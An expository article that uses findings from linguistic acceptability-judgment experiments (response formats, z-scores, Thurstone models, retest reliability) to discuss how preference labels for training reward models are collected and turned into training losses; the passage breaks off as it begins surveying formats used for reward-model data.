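# What acceptability-judgment experiments teach about collecting reliable preference labels

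## What acceptability judgments and preference labels record

An acceptability judgment is a person's report of how good a sentence sounds to them. Linguists have built theories of grammar on such reports since the 1950s. A preference label records which of two model responses to the same prompt a person judged better, and sometimes by how much. Developers of AI systems use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train the system that people talk to. In both cases someone shows a person some language, asks for an opinion and treats the answer as data. Linguists have spent decades measuring how such answers vary with the question, the materials and the people, and developers have to make many of the same choices when they collect preference labels.

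Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, a handbook chapter on the method, discuss two similarly worded questions, *What did you claim that John bought?* and *What did you make the claim that John bought?* English speakers tend to reject questions like the second, which asks about something inside a clause attached to a noun, *the claim*. The rater's task varies between experiments. In *SNAP Judgments*, by Mahowald, Graff and colleagues, raters read both sentences in a pair aloud to themselves and chose the one that sounded more natural. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, by Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), raters saw one sentence at a time and rated its naturalness on a seven-point scale from "Extremely unnatural" to "Extremely natural".

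According to Schütze and Sprouse, linguists also want raters to ignore the rules of "correct" usage, how likely anyone is to say the sentence, and whether its content is true or plausible. A sentence can also be unacceptable even though everybody understands it, as with *What did he wanted?* Experimenters often ask raters to imagine a friend saying the sentence and to judge whether the friend would sound like a native speaker.

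Suppose a rater has to choose the better of two model responses to a user who asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Response A says in two sentences that it boils at about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of the pressure at sea level. Response B wrongly gives the temperature as 85 °C, but its four paragraphs explain clearly why water boils at a lower temperature under low pressure and add advice on cooking pasta at altitude. The rater is not told to ignore truth or plausibility, because the developer wants both to count, along with clarity, completeness, tone and whatever else makes an answer useful.

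### Acceptability and grammaticality

A sentence is grammatical if the speaker's mental grammar generates it, and acceptable if the speaker accepts it on hearing it. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction, and Schütze (2019) traces its history in *The empirical base of linguistics*, first published in 1996. Grammaticality belongs to what speakers know about their language, and acceptability to what they do with that knowledge. Speakers cannot inspect their own grammar, so "grammaticality judgment", a common term in the older literature, is a misnomer. Schütze and Sprouse class acceptability with loudness, brightness and pain. No instrument can measure such perceptions directly, so researchers have to rely on what people report.

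Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, point out that grammar is only one influence on how acceptable a sentence seems. Other influences can make a sentence seem better or worse. Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018) give examples of both in *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*. *The man the woman the child kissed knows jumped* sounds unacceptable but is grammatical. It means that the child kissed the woman, the woman knows the man, and the man jumped. Linguists usually attribute the difficulty to the limits of memory. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical, because the verb should agree with *key*, but readers often accept it with the plural *cabinets* right before the verb.

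A stranger case is *More people have been to Russia than I have*, which most speakers find perfectly good until someone asks them what it means. *More people have been to Russia than elephants have* compares the number of people who have gone with the number of elephants who have gone. With *I* in place of *elephants*, there is no second number to compare. Yet in an early experiment that Wellwood and colleagues report, the sentence with *I* got a mean rating of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. A version with the missing words spelled out, *than I have been to Russia*, got 2.92, though they caution that the repetition may have lowered that score.

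Zhang and colleagues tested sentences of this type on 494 raters, about ten times as many as in the study they were repeating. Raters found *More students have been to Russia than I have* about as natural as a well-formed control sentence, *Many students have been to Russia more than I have*. The ratings may be close partly because this control is somewhat awkward, and raters liked it less than the experiment's other control. Ratings also varied among sentences with the same fault. Versions with *I* or *we* did better relative to their control than versions with *the teacher* or *the teachers*. Zhang and colleagues explain this by proposing that readers infer the message the speaker probably intended, based on how likely anyone is to mean it and how easily it could have been garbled into the sentence they read. Readers then rate the sentence higher when a plausible message is close to the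 actual wording.

Wellwood and colleagues call the sentence ungrammatical, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as an anomaly of meaning. Either way, hundreds of attentive native speakers approve of a sentence that has no coherent interpretation. Preference labels have a similar problem, because a developer wants to know which response is better for the user, but a rater can report only which one seemed better on reading. It is a reasonable guess that raters also give credit for what they took a response to mean, though that guess is based on work on sentences.

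### From intuition to experiment

Schütze gives two reasons to ask people for judgments rather than rely on huge collections of real speech and writing. Such collections rarely contain the unusual sentences on which theories differ, and they never provide negative evidence, the fact that a string of words is *not* part of the language. A sentence can be missing from even a very large collection and still be possible. Recorded speech also contains slips that the speakers would call mistakes.

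For most of the field's history, linguists relied on their own judgments of sentences. In 1957 Chomsky contrasted *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which is nonsensical but grammatical, with the same words in reverse order. He suggested that speakers would read the first with normal intonation and remember it more easily, but he did not run the experiment. In 1969 he conceded that experimental procedures could replace introspection with little loss, but thought that devising them would be a waste of time at that stage of the field. Fred Householder, however, had already argued that intuitions vary too much between speakers and from one moment to the next to decide anything, and in 1972 William Labov concluded that linguists could not go on producing both the theory and the data.

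Schütze took a position between the two camps that has held up well. He kept the judgments but proposed treating them like any other behaviour, with causes that researchers can study and then control for. He borrowed a comparison from the psychologist Thomas Bever, who likened this work to a biologist checking the limits of a microscope before looking at cells. Wayne Cowart's *Experimental Syntax* (1997), a guide to running judgment experiments, appeared a year after Schütze's book and gave the new practice its name.

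Linguists were slow to adopt formal methods. Sprouse and colleagues reviewed the articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010 and found only three on syntax that reported using them. Their own study shows how much larger experiments had become by 2013. They recruited 936 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and tested 150 contrasts from the journal with three response formats. Linguists still disagreed about whether their private intuitions had led them astray in the meantime. Sprouse and colleagues also warn against sharply separating informal from formal methods, since studies differ by degrees in the number of raters, the number of examples of each sentence type, the response options, the raters' training, the instructions and the statistics. Preference labelling is formal in some of these respects but not others. It typically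 involves many raters and an enormous number of items, but often only one or a few judgments of any particular pair.

### How choices become scores

To collect preference labels, a developer has a model write two responses to each of many prompts and asks a rater to choose between them. The reward model that learns from the choices is usually a language model as well, altered so that its output is a single number. Write r_A for the number it assigns to response A and r_B for the number it assigns to response B. The usual link between these scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

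P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. During training the developer adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. When the rater chose A, the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

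with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model currently gives the short answer about Everest a score of 1.5 and the long one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the short answer is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the rater does choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chooses the long answer, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The push on the score difference is equal to the probability that the model had given to the response the rater turned down: 0.27 towards a wider gap in the first case, 0.73 towards a narrower one in the second. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one, whether the surprise comes from a real preference or from a slip of the mouse.

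The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Comparisons can therefore rank responses without showing whether any of them is good. Schütze and Sprouse describe the same limit in forced-choice tasks, where a rater picks the better of two sentences and the choice looks the same whether both are fine or both are terrible.

The size of the gap between the two scores depends on how consistently people choose. If 73% of a large group pick A, a gap of 1 fits their choices best; if 90% pick A, the best gap is about 2.2. A single label doesn't record how consistently people choose, and its loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens. Only labels on similar pairs, or a constraint built into the training, can keep a slight preference from becoming a large difference in score. The model also assumes that each response has the same score for every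 rater, and it treats disagreement between raters as chance.

The developer then trains the main model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats RLHF as a control problem with such a penalty. Direct preference optimization is derived from the solution to that problem. It applies the comparison loss directly to the main model, so it uses the same kind of label as RLHF but needs no separate reward model.

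Human comparisons are no longer the only source of this training signal. A second model can choose between responses, often by following written principles. In a version Anthropic described in 2022, AI-generated labels covered harmlessness and human labels still covered helpfulness. A developer can also have a model grade a response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives a temperature close to 70 °C", and add up the marks. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, using rule-based checks for such problems and reward models of human preference for more general requests. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both preference rewards and verifier-based objectives.

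It is hard to tell from outside how much of a 2026 model's training depends directly on people's comparisons, because developers seldom publish the proportions. These comparisons matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, clarity or the right amount of detail. They also matter indirectly, because developers commonly validate an AI judge by how often it agrees with human raters, and a fault in the human labels can then pass into the automatic ones.

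### Reliability, validity, effect size and power

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which the same question gets the same answer on a second occasion, from the same people or from new ones. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, estimated both kinds for many ways of asking about sentences. If raters repeat their own choices but contradict one another, they probably hold different standards. Raters who can't repeat even their own choices are either facing a hard question or paying too little attention. Schütze reports the linguist James McCawley's observation that acceptability, as Chomsky defined it, is a tendency across many encounters with a sentence. One judgment is a sample from that tendency, so answers should be expected to vary somewhat.

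Validity is the degree to which a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, and a judgment can be repeatable without being valid. Zhang and colleagues got the same high ratings for the sentence about Russia as the earlier, much smaller study, so the result is reliable. The ratings are also a valid measure of how natural the sentence feels, which is what Zhang and colleagues set out to explain. They are not a valid measure of whether the sentence makes sense, and more raters would make them more precise without fixing that. Similarly, if most people prefer the long answer about Everest, collecting more labels will confirm the preference but won't correct the answer's mistaken boiling point of 85 °C.

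Effect size is how large a difference is. For choices, it is the share of raters who choose one item. For ratings, it is usually Cohen's d, the difference between two mean ratings divided by their standard deviation. Mean ratings of 5.0 and 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6 give a d of 0.5. Mahowald and colleagues object that the asterisk linguists use to mark a bad sentence doesn't show whether 51 people in 100 would prefer the unmarked sentence or all 100 would. When they tested 100 published contrasts with a forced choice, 52 showed agreement above 90%. Agreement on the rest ranged down to an even split, and in a few cases most raters preferred the sentence marked as bad. They found no natural break between clear contrasts and doubtful ones. A plain preference label also leaves out effect size, because "A is better" looks the same whether nearly everyone would say so or barely half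 would.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that exists. Psychologists conventionally aim for 80%. Mahowald and colleagues' rating experiment on the same contrasts had 96% power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but 63% power for a difference of 0.2, so it would miss more than a third of real differences that small. Almeida and Sprouse (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, observe that earlier work on the soundness of judgments had looked almost exclusively at false positives rather than missed differences. A developer who tries two versions of the rating instructions on a small batch of pairs and sees no difference may wrongly conclude that the wording does not matter.

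### How far the comparison holds

Acceptability judgments and preference labels are most alike at the moment of judgment. In both tasks, a rater forms a private impression and has to fit it into the available answers, such as two buttons or a seven-point scale, with no external answer key for checking the impression itself. Findings from acceptability experiments about how people use scales, how consistently they repeat their judgments and how their attention lapses therefore have a fair chance of applying to preference labels. Because those findings come from judgments of sentences, only tests on preference data can settle whether they do.

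The materials are much less alike. Sprouse and colleagues matched the words in 1,194 of the 1,200 pairs in their forced-choice experiment, so that the two sentences differed only in the point of grammar under study. A preference for one sentence in such a minimal pair can therefore count as evidence about that point. The two answers about Everest differ in length, tone, structure, extra advice and correctness, so we can't tell from a preference for the longer one which difference led to it, and the rater may not know either.

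Native speakers and preference raters also differ in how qualified they are to judge. Adult native speakers can competently report how their language sounds, with some allowance for dialect, and syntacticians generally assume that the impression arises automatically as they understand a sentence. Judging two long answers takes deliberate work and sometimes knowledge that the rater lacks. Some parts of a response can be looked up, such as the boiling point of water at 8,849 metres, but whether the rater does so depends on time, pay and instructions, and the label doesn't show whether they checked.

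Linguists and developers also use the answers differently. Linguists collect judgments to test a hypothesis about a type of sentence, and they average over many raters and several examples of the type. Zhang and colleagues had 14,820 ratings of 180 critical sentences, about 82 for each. A reward model learns from labels on many different pairs, often with only one label each, and has to generalize to responses that no rater has seen. Random errors partly cancel across that much data, but consistent errors remain, and the next stage of training makes them worse because it trains the model to produce whatever scores highly. A slight preference among raters for longer answers is harmless in any one label but can lead to a model that writes too much. A linguist who suspects that length has affected the ratings can rerun the experiment with the lengths matched, whereas a developer may first notice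 the problem in the finished model.

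## The response formats linguists have compared

Linguists have mostly collected acceptability judgments in four formats. A rater can say yes or no to whether a sentence is acceptable, rate it on a Likert scale, give it a number by magnitude estimation, or pick the better of two sentences in a forced choice. Schütze and Sprouse group yes–no and forced choice as tasks that detect whether two kinds of sentence differ, and the Likert scale and magnitude estimation as tasks that measure how much they differ. In practice the division is loose, because the share of raters who say yes, or who pick one sentence, also tends to grow with the size of the difference.

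### Yes or no

In a yes–no task, the rater sees a single sentence, such as *What did you make the claim that John bought?*, and marks it acceptable or unacceptable. The researcher then reports the share of raters who accepted it, which can reveal finer differences than any single answer. Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (2011), gave German students clauses meaning "that the president has received the sheik", with either the subject or the object first. German grammar allows both orders, but the object-first order sounds less natural out of context. The students accepted 94% of the subject-first clauses and 54% of the object-first ones. On a seven-point scale, the same students' ratings averaged 6.33 for the subject-first clauses and 4.14 for the object-first ones.

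A yes–no answer depends on the rater's threshold for accepting a sentence. Two raters can agree about how good a sentence sounds and still answer differently because one is stricter. If every rater accepts both of two sentences, or rejects both, the answers don't show which is better. Nobody knows whether a rater's threshold coincides with the boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, if there is such a boundary.

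### Likert scales and z-scores

In a Likert-scale task, the rater again sees one sentence, but rates it on a scale that usually has five or seven points, with a label such as "Bad" or "Good" at each end. The researcher averages each sentence's ratings. The difference between two averages estimates how far apart the sentences are in acceptability, and the averages show whether both are good, both bad or somewhere in between. Since every sentence is rated on the same scale, the researcher can compare any two, including pairs nobody planned to compare.

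A rater who finds one sentence slightly better than another may still have to give both a 3, because the scale has no point in between. Averaging also treats all the steps as equal, but a rater may feel that the step from 1 to 2 is much bigger than the step from 4 to 5. Researchers can make the scale clearer by showing raters example sentences for some of the points before the experiment begins. A handbook chapter, *Response Methods in Acceptability Experiments* (2021), argues for anchoring the points with a standard set of sentences, so that a given point means roughly the same to everyone.

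Even with anchors, some raters use only the top of the scale and others only the middle. The usual correction is to convert each rating to a z-score:

z = (rating − that rater's mean) / that rater's standard deviation

Suppose Anna and Ben rate the same four sentences on a seven-point scale. Anna gives them 7, 6, 6 and 5, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Ben gives them 7, 4, 4 and 1, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.12. Anna's 5 becomes (5 − 6) / 0.71 = −1.41, and Ben's 1 becomes (1 − 4) / 2.12 = −1.41. Both sets of ratings become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because Anna and Ben put the sentences in the same order with the same relative spacing and differed only in how they used the scale.

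The conversion matters most when different people rate different sentences. If the researcher had only Anna's rating of the worst sentence and Ben's rating of a middling one, the raw scores would be 5 and 4, which ranks the worse sentence higher. The z-scores, −1.41 and 0, put them in the right order. The conversion assumes, however, that each rater saw a similar mix of good and bad sentences. If Anna's batch had been better than Ben's, z-scores would remove that difference.

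### Forced choice

In a forced-choice task, the rater sees two sentences together, such as *What did you claim that John bought?* and *What did you make the claim that John bought?*, and picks the better one. The result is the share of raters who chose each sentence. Raters don't have to decide what a 5 means or where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so differences in how they use a scale don't affect the result. Each pair is also a self-contained experiment, because raters can judge it sensibly without seeing any other sentences.

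The share of raters who prefer one sentence to another is only an indirect guide to the size of the difference between them. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 65% prefer C to D, the first difference is probably larger. But once nearly everyone prefers A, the share can barely grow, however much worse B becomes. Forced choice also compares only the sentences that were paired in the experiment, so if raters compare A with B and C with D, their answers don't show how A compares with D.

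### The rise of magnitude estimation

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens developed magnitude estimation in the mid-twentieth century to measure sensations such as loudness and brightness. The experimenter presents a reference tone, gives it a number, and asks people to number other tones in proportion, so that a tone twice as loud gets twice the number. In 1975 Stevens suggested using the method outside perception, and Milton Lodge later applied it to social judgments such as the prestige of a person's position. Lodge found that the estimates correlated with measurable quantities such as income.

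Ellen Gurman Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace brought the method into linguistics in 1996, in *Magnitude estimation of linguistic acceptability*. They wanted to replace linguists' informal judgments with controlled experiments, but they also objected to the scales that experimenters were using. A scale with a few fixed points can't record all the distinctions people can make, and its steps may not be equal. Magnitude estimation was meant to fix both problems by letting raters use any positive number, including fractions, with the reference sentence as the unit of measurement. Bard and her colleagues used it to detect fine differences among Italian verbs, which form compound past tenses with either "have" or "be" but vary in how strongly they are tied to one of the two.

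Langsford and colleagues used a typical version of the task. Their reference sentence, *Who said that my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?*, had a value of 100. Raters were to give 200 to a sentence they found twice as good and 50 to one they found half as good. They first practised estimating the lengths of lines until they came close to the true values. Researchers usually take the logarithm of each response before averaging, so that going from 50 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200 and one enormous number can't dominate the result. The reference sentence should be of middling quality, because if it is excellent, nearly every other sentence has to fit between 0 and 100.

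The method quickly became popular. WebExp's *Demo Paradigm*, a guide to running such experiments online, recommended it over five- and seven-point scales, describing it as fine-grained and highly replicable. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) extended the parallel with loudness and brightness by proposing a law for acceptability like those psychologists had found for physical sensations.

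Researchers can check estimates of loudness against the measured energy of a tone, but they have no such check for acceptability. Supporters of magnitude estimation responded with cross-modal matching, in which raters expressed the same judgments in two ways, such as numbers and the lengths of drawn lines, to test whether the two agreed. Agreement indicates that raters are consistent, but it can't establish that they are judging ratios.

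### Can people judge ratios of acceptability?

In 1996 the psychologist Louis Narens separated two assumptions behind magnitude estimation and proposed a test for each. The first is that people can judge ratios. If they can, their judgments should be commutative, meaning that doubling a loudness and then tripling the result gives the same loudness as tripling first. The second is that people use number words in their mathematical sense. If they do, their judgments should also be multiplicative, so that doubling and then tripling gives the same loudness as a single adjustment to "six times as loud".

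Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran both tests on loudness by having people adjust the volume of a tone. Their adjustments were commutative but not multiplicative. People could apparently judge ratios of loudness, but the ratio they produced for "three times as loud" was not actually three.

Jon Sprouse adapted the commutativity test for sentences in 2011, in *A test of the cognitive assumptions of magnitude estimation*. Researchers can't adjust a sentence to make it exactly twice as acceptable, so he had to look for sentences that already stood in the right ratios. Suppose a rater compares everything with sentence X, worth 100, and gives sentence Y 150 and sentence Z 200, so Y is one and a half times as good as X and Z is twice as good. The researcher then makes Y the reference, worth 100, and looks for a sentence that the rater scores at 200. Next, the researcher makes Z the reference,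 also worth 100, and looks for a sentence scored at 150. Both searches should find the same sentence, one three times as good as X, because 1.5 × 2 = 2 × 1.5.

To improve the chance of finding such sentences, Sprouse used each of eight sentences in turn as the reference. He also simulated how many matches would occur by chance. The raters failed even the commutativity test, which loudness judgments had passed. Schütze and Sprouse conclude that people can't make ratio comparisons of acceptability.

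A likely reason is that acceptability has no zero. "Twice as loud" makes sense because silence is zero loudness, but it is unclear what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. Raters seem to cope by turning the task into a Likert scale of their own, with no fixed ends. They may use any positive number, but they mostly reuse a small set of round ones, such as multiples of five or ten.

### Do more response options carry more information?

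Magnitude estimation could still be useful without true ratios, because raters may be able to tell dozens of levels of acceptability apart, more than a seven-point scale lets them report. Weskott and Fanselow tested this by having students judge the same German sentences in different formats two weeks apart. One group gave yes–no answers and seven-point ratings, and another gave yes–no answers and magnitude estimates.

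Linguists compared the formats using eta-squared, the share of the variation in judgments that the factor under study, here word order, accounts for. If eta-squared is 0.60, word order accounts for 60% of the variation. More response options always allow more variation, but they carry more information only if the extra variation is related to the sentences.

In the first experiment, on clauses like the one about the president and the sheik, word order accounted for 95% of the variation in yes–no answers in both groups, 96% in seven-point ratings and 98% in magnitude estimates. In the second, which used a milder contrast, the figures were 91% and 83% for the two sets of yes–no answers, 92% for seven-point ratings and 96% for magnitude estimates. Weskott and Fanselow treat the formats as equivalent here, apart from the 83% figure. Magnitude estimation was slightly ahead both times, but each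 experiment had only eight sentences, in two versions each, and Weskott and Fanselow knew of no procedure for testing whether two eta-squared values differ.

In Weskott and Fanselow's third experiment, magnitude estimation did worse than a seven-point scale. Twenty-four students judged three orders of sentences such as "Then the teacher explained the proof to the student", once in each format. When the researchers averaged the judgments for each sentence, word order accounted for 88% of the variation in both formats. When they averaged them for each student, it accounted for 79% in the seven-point ratings and only 54% in the magnitude estimates. The students differed from one another much more when they could choose their own numbers, and the differences had little to do with word order. Weskott and Fanselow call this spurious variance and speculate that the freedom of the task produces it.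 They had taken logarithms of the estimates but hadn't converted them to z-scores, which might have removed some of this variance.

These results come from word order in one language, but the large English study by Sprouse and colleagues had similar results. When different raters judged the same 300 sentence types on a seven-point scale and by magnitude estimation, their average ratings correlated at 0.99. In one analysis of those experiments, the seven-point scale confirmed 130 of 148 published contrasts, magnitude estimation confirmed 127, and forced choice confirmed 140.

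Some linguists had also taken the smooth gradations in magnitude estimates as evidence that grammaticality itself comes in degrees. Weskott and Fanselow reply that an older German study found practically the same gradations with a five-point scale. Graded responses also don't imply that the system behind them is graded. For example, listeners are sensitive to small variations in a consonant when given the right task, but in ordinary conversation they hear it as one consonant or another.

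### Six measures of the same 300 sentences

Langsford and colleagues compared the formats on a wider range of sentences and also checked how consistent the answers were when the tests were repeated. They took one pair of sentences for each of 150 contrasts from Sprouse and colleagues' materials. The linguists who published each contrast had judged one sentence in the pair acceptable and the other not. One set of raters gave Likert ratings, using five buttons between "Bad" and "Good", and also chose between two sentences drawn at random from the whole collection. Another set gave magnitude estimates and chose between the two sentences of each original pair, here called matched pairs. In both choice tasks, raters could also answer that the two sentences were equally acceptable, so the choices weren't strictly forced.

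The four tasks yielded six measures, because Langsford and colleagues analysed two of the tasks in two ways. They averaged the magnitude estimates with and without converting them to z-scores. For the random pairs, they calculated how often raters had chosen each sentence, and also estimated its score with a statistical model.

Each rater answered 40 questions in each of two tasks. Some then searched for the difference between pairs of nearly identical flickering pictures, which was meant to make them forget their answers. They then answered the same questions again in a new order. Other raters answered only once. After excluding people who failed simple attention checks or were otherwise ineligible, Langsford and colleagues had 135 people in each of the two retested groups, and 127 and 137 in the two groups that answered once.

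The retest with the same people measures how much each person's answers change. Any additional disagreement in the retest with new people must come from differences between people in their sense of the language or use of the response format, or from the new selection of questions.

### Turning random choices into a scale

How often raters choose a sentence from random pairs depends on which sentences it was paired with, so a mediocre sentence paired with several terrible ones will look excellent. Langsford and colleagues corrected for this with a model based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 "law of comparative judgment."

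The model gives every sentence a position on a single scale of acceptability. When a rater looks at A and B, the impression that each makes varies somewhat from its position, as it might on a different day or after a distracting noise. The rater compares the two impressions and picks the better one if the difference exceeds a personal threshold. If it doesn't, the rater answers "equally acceptable". Write α_A and α_B for the two positions, σ for how much the difference between impressions varies for this rater, and C for the threshold. Then

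P(A chosen) = Φ((α_A − α_B − C) / σ)

P(B chosen) = Φ((α_B − α_A − C) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, falls below z. The remaining probability goes to "equally acceptable".

If A lies 10 units above B, with σ = 10 and a threshold of C = 5, the rater chooses A with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, chooses B with probability Φ(−1.5), or 7%, and calls them equal the other 24% of the time. A more cautious rater with the same impressions but a threshold of 15 would choose A only 31% of the time and answer "equal" 69% of the time. Because the model estimates a threshold for each person, the cautious rater's extra "equal" answers need not shrink the estimated distance between the sentences. With a threshold of zero, nobody answers "equal", and the formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in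 place of the logistic one.

The fitting procedure then searches for the positions, thresholds and amounts of variation that best account for all the choices. Beating a good sentence raises a sentence's position more than beating a bad one. Three hundred sentences make 44,850 possible pairs, but the 135 raters made only 5,400 choices, so they saw at most about an eighth of the pairs. The model fills in the rest by assuming that acceptability is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than D, then A is better than D. It also assumes that all raters share the same underlying positions. Neither assumption is entirely safe, and Langsford and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judgments of sentences were not transitive.

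### What the retests found

For each of the 150 contrasts, Langsford and colleagues checked whether a measure showed one sentence to be significantly better or showed no significant difference. They then counted how many of these results changed on the retests.

| Measure | Undecided, of 150 | Changed with same people | Changed with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Likert scale, z-scores | 24 | 11 | 17 |
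| Random pairs, Thurstone model | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Magnitude estimation, z-scores | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms only | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Random pairs, raw shares | 49 | 26 | 27 |

The measures differed significantly in how many contrasts they left undecided, but not in how many verdicts changed. Matched pairs left the fewest undecided, which is unsurprising because raters compared the two sentences directly. With the other measures, each comparison had to be inferred from judgments that raters had made separately or against unrelated sentences.

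The analysis made almost as much difference as the format. The Thurstone model settled 18 more contrasts than the raw shares did from the same choices. Converting the magnitude estimates to z-scores settled 9 more contrasts and reduced the number of verdicts that changed with new people from 28 to 21. Z-scores remove differences in how people use numbers, so much of the noise in magnitude estimation probably comes from those differences, as Weskott and Fanselow had suspected.

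Langsford and colleagues also correlated all the sentences' scores across occasions. Every measure was highly reliable, and somewhat more so when the same people judged the sentences again than when new people did. The gap was statistically significant only for magnitude estimation and for the raw shares from random pairs. The raw shares probably showed this gap because each sentence was compared with a new set of sentences.

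Likert ratings and Thurstone scores had a correlation of about 0.95, and switching from one to the other introduced no more variation than repeating either with new people. This answers much of the old worry that Likert scales distort judgments. The Thurstone scores came from people's choices and didn't depend on a scale supplied by the researchers, so the two sets of scores should have diverged if the five-point scale had badly distorted judgments. Individual raters still couldn't express small differences with only five points, but averaging about 18 ratings per sentence recovered them.

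### Why only matched pairs reversed

Every verdict that changed in the table went from a significant difference to no decision, or the other way around. With the full set of raters, no measure produced a reversal, in which one sentence was significantly better on one occasion and the other was significantly better on the next. Langsford and colleagues then repeated the analysis with random subsets of 30 to 120 raters. In the smaller subsets, matched pairs sometimes produced reversals, but no other measure did.

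Reversals are a side effect of the format's sensitivity. With 30 raters answering 40 questions each, every matched pair gets an average of eight choices. By the test that Langsford and colleagues used, a split of seven to one is a significant preference, but six to two is not. If 60% of all speakers prefer A, and answers of "equally acceptable" are ignored, a sample of eight will favour A by at least seven to one about 11% of the time and B by that much about 1% of the time. Most samples will show no significant preference. Those that do will all make a mild preference look overwhelming, and roughly one in 13 of them will favour B, so a second small sample can contradict the first.

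The other measures tended to leave close contrasts undecided where matched pairs favored one sentence, occasionally the wrong one. With 30 raters, each sentence got about four ratings, which usually varied too much to show a significant difference between two similar sentences. With 135 raters, each matched pair got about 36 choices, and the results no longer favored the wrong sentence.

Results from matched pairs also differed most from the published judgments. Even with the full set of raters, the sentence that linguists had marked as worse was preferred in 14 of the 150 contrasts, compared with no more than two for any other measure. Langsford and colleagues think that most of these are real preferences too small for the other measures to detect. In a few cases, though, showing the sentences together may have created the preference. For example, linguists had marked *There are leaves green*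 as worse than *There are leaves burnt*, and the measures that didn't show the two together gave the same result, but raters who saw them side by side preferred the sentence with *green*. The sentences differ only in their last word, so the comparison draws attention to *burnt* and *green*, and leaves are usually green. The same people made the same choice on the retest, though the new group showed no significant preference. A developer who shows raters two responses side by side may run a similar risk if the responses differ in a striking way that has little to do with quality, but the evidence here is about sentences.

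### Joint presentation, response options and labels

Unlike a Likert scale, matched pairs let the rater see both sentences at once, offer fewer possible answers and don't require the rater to interpret a scale. Any of these differences could explain the greater sensitivity of matched pairs. In an earlier comparison of the four standard formats, Almeida and Sprouse found that forced choice was the best at detecting differences, that the Likert scale and magnitude estimation performed nearly equally well, and that yes–no was usually the weakest, but they couldn't tell from this ranking which feature of forced choice was responsible.

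In *The effect of three basic task features*, Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020) broke the formats down into three features: whether raters saw related sentences singly or together, how many response options they had, and whether the options were labeled. They added six new experiments to the four existing ones to examine these features separately and in combination. Showing related sentences together gave a clear advantage whatever response scale the raters used.

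So a researcher can get much of the benefit of forced choice while still collecting ratings. Raters could see *What did you claim that John bought?* and *What did you make the claim that John bought?* on one screen and rate each of them. Their ratings would show which one they preferred, by how much, and whether either was any good. This would still risk cases like the burnt and green leaves, because that risk comes from seeing the sentences together, whatever kind of answer raters give.

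Marty and colleagues also found that sliders had good sensitivity. A slider lets the rater mark any point along a line, so it offers as many options as magnitude estimation but requires no arithmetic. The trouble with magnitude estimation may therefore have been the numbers and ratios rather than the unlimited choice, though the experiments weren't designed to test that explanation. The three features also interacted in several subtle ways. For example, the effect of adding response options may depend on what else the rater sees, so a designer can't pick the best setting for each feature and expect the gains to add up.

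### Choosing a format

A forced choice between matched items suits a researcher who knows in advance which two things to compare and mainly wants to know which is better. It detects small differences that other formats miss. Langsford and colleagues insist on several different pairs for each contrast, so that one odd combination of words can't decide the outcome. When the sample is very small, researchers should treat even a lopsided vote with caution.

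Few formats work better than the Likert scale for a researcher who wants to compare many items, measure the distances between them or find out whether any of them is good. Converting the ratings to z-scores removes most of the differences in how people use the scale. New sentences are also easy to add, since raters can judge them without comparing them with the old ones. Comparing random pairs and fitting a Thurstone model gives nearly the same results and avoids the question of what the points on a scale mean, but each new sentence must be compared with a range of others before the model can place it. The raw share of pairs a sentence wins is a poor substitute, because it depends on the quality of the other sentences as well as its own.

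A yes–no question makes sense when the threshold itself matters, as when an editor has to decide whether a sentence is fit to print. In that case, the researcher wants to know, among other things, how strict each judge is. When the aim is to detect a difference, variation in strictness mostly makes that harder. The original argument for using magnitude estimation in linguistics has failed, since people can't judge ratios of acceptability and their numbers carry no more information than ratings on a seven-point scale. A researcher who wants finer responses than a Likert scale allows can use a slider.

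## Choices, ratings and strength of preference in reward-model data

Developers who collect preference labels choose among much the same formats as linguists do, but they also have to turn each answer into a training loss, whereas a linguist can just average the answers. The format limits what a rater can report, and the loss determines how much of that information is used to train the reward model.

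### The formats in use

In a plain choice between the short, correct answer about boiling water on Everest (A) and the long one with the wrong temperature (B), the rater can only pick A or B. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave raters a third option, "equal".

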